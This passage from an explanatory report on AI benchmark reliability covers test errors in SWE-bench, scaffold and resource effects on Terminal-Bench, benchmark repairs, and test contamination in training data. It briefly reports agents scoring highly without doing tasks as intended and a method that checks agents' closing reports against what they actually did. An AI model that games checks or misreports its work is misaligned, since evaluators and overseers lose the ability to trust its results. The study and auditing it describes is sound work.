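Each study corrected for only one type of error, so neither score is a fair estimate. One correction removes patches that had passed and the other restores patches that had failed, so they don't overlap. Applying both gives 394 − 83 + 45 = 356 tasks, or 71.2%. This estimate is still rough, because nobody has run the 45 restored patches against stronger tests. On these figures, the agent's score on the same patches can vary by more than 25 points depending on the tests used.

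### When the scores inform safety decisions

OpenAI says evaluations like these inform its deployment and safety decisions. In 2024 it used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model could act autonomously, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tracks SWE-Bench Pro scores on its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives grounding safety discussions as one reason for doing so.

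For this purpose, false rejection is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look less capable than it is. A company choosing a coding agent has more reason to worry about false acceptance, since it would pay for patches that pass the tests but don't work. Loosening a test to prevent false rejections may cause false acceptances, so benchmark makers need to check any repair against both correct and incorrect patches.

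OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models instead of taking them from old pull requests. But finding faults in existing tasks has become cheap. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges assessed 1,343 tasks for $94.

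## Agents, scaffolds and machine resources

Hidden tests check only what an agent has produced by the time it stops. That output depends on the model, the scaffold, the machine's memory and processors, the time limit and the network connection. A score on an agentic test measures all of these together, along with any faults in the tests.

### One Terminal-Bench task from start to verdict

Terminal-Bench gives agents jobs to do at a command line, such as compiling software or training a model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a set of tests, a sample solution and a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and software. Each task also has limits on processors, memory and time.

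Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) describes an example task in which the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews with the program fastText. The finished file must be smaller than 150 MB, and the classifier must label at least 62% of a private set of reviews correctly.

The harness starts the container, which holds the training reviews, and passes the instruction to the scaffold. With Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, the model replies with commands in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs them and returns the output. The model might look at the data, install fastText, train a classifier, check its size and try again with other settings. This continues until the agent stops or runs out of time.

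The harness then runs the task's test script. In Harbor, the software that administers current versions of Terminal-Bench, the script writes the result to a file as a number. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, so an agent that produces a 160 MB classifier with 70% accuracy gets no credit. Leaderboard scores average five runs of the whole benchmark, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

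The agent gets the same failing result whether the model chose bad training settings, the fastText download stalled, training needed more memory than the container had, or time ran out before the agent saved the file.

### One model with several scaffolds

Published scores for the same model can differ widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most such comparisons use only one run of each model and scaffold combination, though, and some scaffolds score poorly only because nobody connected them to the benchmark properly. In one study, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

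In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the scaffold, which they call a harness, with the variation between repeated runs on the same scaffold. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They disabled network access so that agents could not look up the published fixes. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the four models they ran on a set of 445 tasks that excludes the 45 hardest. Cells with several figures show repeated runs, and the Claude row covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

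| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differed by 0.2 points. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek, all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which on its own would count as statistically significant.

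Among the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the result on 13%, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Switching models changed the result on 26%.

The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hardest tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The Qwen deficit seems to involve replies that reached the maximum length. When this happens, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, and 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended there. Liu and Han repeated 73 affected tasks twice with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This gain of six or seven tasks per run is worth about 1.5 points on the full set, so the length limit may explain only part of the deficit.

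Scaffolds differed more in cost than in success. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much with Claude Code as with OpenCode, without a detectable gain. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took more steps and used the most tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points in success and up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task.

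Liu and Han's three scaffolds are all well-developed products, which may be why they performed so similarly. Kapoor and colleagues found larger effects when they compared scaffolds built for specific benchmarks with their own general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold did better in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so testing both developers' models with only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one developer.

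It's unclear how often the choice of scaffold changes which model wins. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order under three scaffold settings, but three models are too few to generalize from. No scaffold is best in general. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four scaffolds on six benchmarks and found that their ranking varied with both the model and the benchmark. They also recorded whether each attempt ended normally with a result that the tests could read. An agent can finish without errors but not solve the task, or crash after solving it, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the model or the scaffold needs fixing.

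Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and scaffold, but its ranking lists only the best combination for each model. This favors models that people have tried with many scaffolds, for the same reason that picking the best of several temperature settings inflates a score.

### Memory limits

A score can change with the machine even when the model and scaffold stay the same. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores had not matched the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks in the company's runs were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

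A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit above which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for the task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The service behind the leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model and scaffold throughout.

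| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to about three times the specification, the extra memory mainly absorbed brief spikes in use. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score did not rise significantly because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

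In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing several large data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. A generous limit therefore makes the task easier for models that use large packages, while a tight one rewards code that needs little memory. Either limit could be reasonable, but scores obtained under different limits are not comparable.

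The threshold of three is approximate. The difference below it was not significant but may not have been zero, and scores at moderate settings varied by just under 2 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other developers' models. The effect's size also depends on the benchmark. Five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, probably because those tasks need less memory.

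Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both the guaranteed amount of machine resources and the shutdown limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

### Time limits

Time limits can affect scores more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. The harness still tests whatever a timed-out agent has left in the container, and about 12% of timed-out attempts passed.

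At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with the Terminus 2 scaffold, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points. Most of Codex's advantage at the standard limits therefore came from its speed.

Vals AI got the opposite result with the newer GPT-5.5 on the same version of the benchmark, so neither scaffold is consistently better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% with Terminus 2 and 57.3% with Codex. The Codex runs averaged under three and a half minutes per task, half as long as the Terminus 2 runs, so slowness probably doesn't explain Codex's lower score.

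A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the model's host responds. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic, though it did not measure the effect. The same open model could score higher on a fast host than on a slow one, even if its answers were no better.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat it before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. At ICML 2026, Buchanan and colleagues reported defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, which they had repaired in version 2.1. In 16 tasks the instruction and the tests disagreed, in 12 something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, and 8 had too little memory or other problems with the environment. Some tasks had more than one defect.

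A task's instruction and tests can disagree. In query-optimize, for example, the instruction asked for PostgreSQL, but the tests expected output from a different database system, Spark SQL (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The repairs greatly changed some success rates, averaged over agents.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
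| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| train-fasttext (the Yelp task) | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The Yelp task stayed hard after its tests were fixed, so the faulty tests did not fully explain its low success rate. The tests for overfull-hbox had accepted wrong results because a broken environment left them without the correct answer to compare against.

AI agents did much of the auditing. They read each task, logs of earlier attempts and users' complaints, and proposed repairs for the maintainers to review. They caught 20 of the 28 faulty tasks on the final list and flagged 15 that were not on it. This comparison isn't an independent test, because the agents' reports had helped to produce the list.

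When a task's instruction and tests disagree, maintainers can change either one. Earlier fixes published by the Chinese developer Z.ai usually added the tests' hidden requirements to the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests require can give away part of the answer.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained 12.1 points, the most of any agent. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so agents that could rarely solve hard tasks gained little from the repairs.

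The ranking of the 19 agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. This is good evidence that the faults had not made weak agents look strong, but weaker evidence about the order of agents with similar scores. Sixty-one of the tasks had not changed, which by itself keeps the two rankings similar, and a correlation of 0.958 is possible even if twelve of the 19 agents moved two places each.

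Scores still need to be accurate when the ranking of agents is stable. A company deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use, or a developer checking whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, needs to know how much it can do, which they can't learn from its rank. A fault that helped or hurt every agent equally would also leave the ranking unchanged.

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method: they ran the tasks with ample resources, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. With this limit, speed hardly affects the score, so anyone who needs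 a fast agent has to check running times separately.

Version numbers now indicate what evaluators have to redo. If the first number changes, for instance because tasks have more memory, evaluators must rerun the agents. If only the second changes, because a test was too strict, they can regrade saved results. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid. Snorkel AI, a data company, already lists results for version 4.1, with a best score of 71.2%.

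### Impossible tasks and changing websites

Faults are common in agentic benchmarks, not only in Terminal-Bench. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. They checked whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the outcome check passes all successful attempts and no others. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks, seven had faulty outcome checks, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

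In the airline section of the customer-service test τ-bench, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the airline's database unchanged, so the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success on these tasks. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged. It therefore passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

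This fault can also inflate a real agent's score. An agent that completed half of the possible requests and crashed on every impossible one would get 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 69%. Under the checklist, benchmark makers should report suitable baselines, and the score of an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem at once.

Other tasks work at first but break later. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites and checks outcomes by looking for particular page elements. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined its Chrome section, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, a leading open-source agent, by 28 points, the maximum possible loss from 13 broken tasks out of 46.

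Benchmark makers can give agents saved copies of websites, which don't change, but this makes the test less realistic. Saving only part of the environment is not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed the contents of its containers, but agents could still use the internet, and the packages and pages they relied on kept changing. Rerunning the sample solutions catches many of the tasks that break this way, since a task is broken if its own solution no longer passes.

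### Reading the logs and rechecking scores

Readers cannot tell from a score alone which of these problems affected a run. Kapoor and colleagues kept the logs of all 21,730 runs on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard and used a language model to search 1,634 of them, from three benchmarks, for particular kinds of behaviour. They checked a sample of the results by hand.

In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, because agents also recover from such problems. In more than 60% of the failures on two benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction. Some of these violations resulted from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions require a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required an answer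 marked as unsuccessful. Models sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as wrong.

The logs also showed that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. This error counts the same as giving up, though it would be much worse for a customer. On the same airline benchmark, the researchers found that a scaffold from the official repository included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard the results of runs they had already paid for.

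Audits in 2026, including Shao, Chen and colleagues' *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, found that agents could score highly on many benchmarks without doing the tasks as intended.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose checking recorded passes in four ways. They rerun the benchmark's grader on the saved output, trace whether the agent computed its answer, compare its closing report with what happened, and repeat the task five times to see whether the result holds. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) passed all four checks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 76 of 180 did (42.2%).

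These figures don't mean that most of the passes were false. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for rejection was that the five runs disagreed, which happened for 68 of the 180 passes. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task passes five times in a row only 59% of the time, so requiring all five runs to agree rejects many results from fairly reliable agents. The rule is also noisy. In two separate series of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, results were unstable on 25% of tasks in one series and 46% in the other, and differences between the two sets of tasks don't explain the gap.

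The other checks give more direct evidence that something is wrong with a pass. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers that the agent had not computed, their method caught 36 of 38. It caught only 2 of 45 when a script had written the planted answer, because those answers looked computed. The method also needs the agent's log, its output and a grader that others can run, so it can't be used when a developer publishes only a score.

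## Test material in training data

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers. Removing the answer options should make this harder, since the model has to write a whole solution instead of recalling a letter, but how much harder depends on what the model has memorized.

### What a model can remember

| What the model remembers | How it raises a score | What removes the advantage |
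|---|---|---|
| An option letter, such as C | The model picks C without working anything out | Reordering or removing the options |
| A final answer, such as 417 | Any working that ends in 417 gets full marks | Changing the numbers |
| A worked solution | The model repeats the steps, or recalls the one that makes the problem easy | A problem that needs a different method |
| A code change | The model knows where to make the repair and what to call new functions | A bug that nobody has fixed in public |
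| The style of a task | The model does better on new questions of the same type | A different type of question |

Requiring models to generate answers fully protects a test only against memorized multiple-choice letters. A model that has memorized the final answer still gets full marks on most mathematics tests. A model that has memorized a code change can even outscore a more capable one, because some SWE-bench tests reject correct repairs that use names the tests don't expect.

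Nwadike and colleagues use "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction, which usually fails unless the wording of a question has barely changed. They use "comprehension" for learned associations that still work after rewording but don't require a step-by-step search for an answer. Familiarity with the style of a task counts as comprehension in this sense, so rewording a question won't remove it.

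### Planted copies of a mathematics test

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recall written solutions by training small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none, but at around 100 copies their scores rose sharply. Every model tested scored close to zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the gain came entirely from recall.

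Long solutions are hard to recall because one wrong token can lead to errors in everything after it. If a model reproduces each token with 99% probability, it reproduces 100 tokens without error 37% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. Random sampling makes errors more likely. For the largest model, trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

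Later training can also weaken the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more training on new text diluted the effect of the planted copies. Training on MATH's separate practice problems made the test solutions more predictable for models that had seen few copies of the test. It made the solutions less predictable for models that had seen more than ten copies, apparently because the new training overwrote what those models had memorised.

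These results probably overstate the protection for large models. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters and could not do competition mathematics, so it could only recite memorized solutions. A stronger model needs to remember only the key idea or the final number and can write the rest in its own words.

### Finishing half a question

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024, did so for more than half of the questions in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

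| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question with a condition that matched the real one, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama generated a different question about divisors.

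The zeros on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model, make it very unlikely that Qwen is just good at guessing how questions end. A few endings can be guessed, since both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions exactly when given the first 80% of each.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when it saw only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The model may have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it, so this result doesn't establish that it had memorised the answers. Wu and colleagues found coherent working in its responses, and sometimes valid Python code that had not been run. They take this as a sign that the training data included worked solutions.

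### Why random rewards raised some scores

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain a strange result in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most reasoning models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

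In GRPO, the training method used here, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes the tokens in higher-rewarded answers more likely and those in lower-rewarded answers less likely. If the rewards are random, the increases and decreases for each token should cancel out on average.

A safety limit called clipping upsets this balance. It stops a training step from pushing a token's probability further once the probability has moved a certain proportion, such as 20%, from its old value. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can hold back decreases but never increases. Over many random rewards, the token becomes more likely. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6 and the pushes roughly cancel, so random rewards strengthen what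 the model already tends to do.

Researchers disagree about what caused Qwen's gains. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to useful behaviour learned in pretraining, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code, while Wu and colleagues attribute them to memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model is. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its probabilities.

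To test the memory explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

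This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being unseen. Their answers are often long decimals, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Long calculations also leave little room for choosing a better method, so a habit other than recall could help with competition problems but not with these.

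Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen was trained with wrong rewards, it got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the questions and answers together. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced Qwen's recall to layers 18 to 20 and could raise or lower its performance on contaminated tests by adjusting particular neurons. The small gains on LiveMathBench came on the same questions whether rewards were correct, wrong or random, which they attribute to learning the answer format.

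Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion. They also used Minerva Math as one of their two main contaminated tests because its scores had changed so much. But Wu and colleagues found almost no recall of Minerva questions, so either the model had memorized the answers without the wording of the questions, or something other than memorization raised the scores.

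A low starting score explains some of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers on this kind of training measured the untrained models badly, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher score is right, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain came from the models getting used to the template.

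The instructions in the prompt also affect what a model learns. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens and again assigned rewards by coin toss. The effect of training on OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B depended on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither version contained a question to recall, so the instruction alone can make a difference.

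*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but much weaker evidence that memory accounts for the whole gain.

### Asking models about SWE-bench

OpenAI began looking for contamination in SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

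OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, original repair and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's response. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared.

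All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function it came from. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and a request for the full text, but produced the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. The published GPT-5.2 example is less striking because the hint already suggested most of the fix, which was to skip a database query when the username is missing. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the original fix and not in the hint.

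GPT-5 had the original repairs, so it could have given away the answers. OpenAI therefore had another judge check each case of strong contamination for leaks from GPT-5, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published. When OpenAI used the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found far fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair. This difference makes it less likely that persistent questioning alone produced the matches.

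OpenAI did not publish an overall contamination rate for any of the models, so its examples show that exposure occurred but not how many points it added. Some exposure is unavoidable. A model trained on recent Python code will know how Django 4.1 works, which is useful to programmers. This knowledge becomes a problem only when a benchmark asks for a fix that Django's developers have already published.

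### How detectors work

Only people with access to the training data can search it for runs of words from a test. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers reported that they had used such a search to try to remove MATH problems from their training data but could not rule out reworded copies. They had some evidence against memorization, since their model solved some problems in only a few percent of its attempts.

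Other detectors check whether the model gives a text unusually high probability. The simplest averages the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. Min-K% averages only the least probable fifth, because new text, unlike memorised text, usually contains a few surprising words. LiRA compares the text's probability under the model with its probability under a second model, to correct for text that any model could easily predict.

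CoDeC, another detector, places other questions from the same benchmark before the one it is checking. Such examples usually make new text easier for a model to predict, so CoDeC flags a question as memorised if they make it harder to predict. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) found that CoDeC flagged 45.9% of MATH and 28.2% of GSM8K as memorised by Qwen3-4B. It flagged none of a GSM8K version in which they had redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

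These percentages are hard to interpret. CoDeC also flagged 14.9% of MATH for Pythia-1.4B, a model whose training data Senatorov and colleagues say is older than the benchmark. The flagged problems may be false alarms, or they may have been online before anyone collected them for the benchmark. The zero for the altered questions is weak evidence too, because examples would help a model predict any text in such an unusual format. A model may also recognise a question without remembering its answer.

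### Why detectors fail on reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten contamination detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They split six benchmarks in half and trained on only one half, so they knew which questions each model had seen. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 ordinary examples using supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. For the contaminated version, they added three copies of each test question from the training half, with a long solution written by a stronger model. Contamination raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%.

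The contaminated model then received further reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table shows how often a detector scores a question the model has seen higher than one it hasn't, averaged over the six benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | After contaminated training | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Average log-probability | 75.5% | 61.3% |
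| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% (most probable fifth of tokens) | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Completing a partial question | 52.8% | 52.2% |

Asking the model to complete partial questions hardly detected contamination even before reinforcement learning, probably because supervised training had taught the model to predict the solutions and not the questions. This method, which exposed Qwen's knowledge of MATH-500, could therefore miss contamination added after pretraining.

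The model still retained what it had learned from the test, even though the signals of contamination had weakened. After the same reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated model scored 45.6% and an uncontaminated one scored 40.5%, a difference of about 5 points. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points of remaining inflation because they compare the contaminated model with the clean model before reinforcement learning. Four more rounds of ordinary supervised training did not hide the contamination.

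Clipping appears to be the main cause. Without it, reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability detector's result only from 75.5% to 73.3%. Reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its own successful answers, including answers to questions it has never seen. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping limits how much the model learns from its most unusual successes, which are more common on unseen questions, so typical successes guide the training. The model's confidence on unseen questions then catches up with its confidence on seen questions.

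Detection was also poor when contamination was the last step in training. Wang and colleagues took four models that could already reason and trained them only on test questions with long solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and the smallest gain among the four was 2.7 points. Results for the detector LiRA ranged from 52% to 66%, and most other detectors did about as well as guessing.

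Long reasoning weakens the signals here in two ways. The detectors don't have the solutions used in training, so they must score the model's own responses, which vary between attempts. Training on long solutions also made the models more confident on similar questions they had not seen, which left little difference between seen and unseen questions. The results for a single AIME test are imprecise because, with only 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, a useless detector would typically score about 11 points above or below 50%. But the detectors also did badly on OlympiadBench, which has 674 questions.

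### Test questions in reinforcement learning

Contamination can also enter during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors performed close to chance in this case, and proposed a better one. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) report better detection by measuring how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

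So far, there is little evidence that brief exposure of this kind raises scores much. When Wang and colleagues added test questions to the reinforcement learning of an otherwise clean Qwen model, it scored 39.7%, compared with 40.5% without them. The same change raised a Llama model's score from 35.4% to 37.6%. Wang and colleagues consider the effect insignificant after short training. This is probably because the training doesn't show the model solutions, only whether its own attempts succeeded, so it learns little from problems it can't already solve some of the time. Longer training could have more effect.

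Olmo 3's training data is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that its reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the problem. The model got only 36.9% of the puzzles right, so it had clearly not memorised half the test, though nobody knows what it would have scored without the copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave it supervised training on half of the puzzles with worked solutions, its score on that half rose by 11.5 points.

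### Reworded test questions

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for questions equivalent to test items but worded differently. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data. Software picked out passages similar in meaning to test items, and a language model judged whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other. They found an equivalent for every item in MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of Codeforces programming problems.

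Developers' usual filters would have caught few of these equivalents. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the methods described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with several others. The best single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces equivalents, and all of them together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%.

The result for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain a function that does this. Removing every equivalent of MBPP's solutions would remove much of the ordinary material from which people learn to program.

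To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems with no equivalents in the Olmo data they searched. They added reworded versions of half the test to the training data, at a rate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each question. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than they did after clean training. But the rate was estimated from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, so it may be far too high for harder benchmarks. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during clean training.

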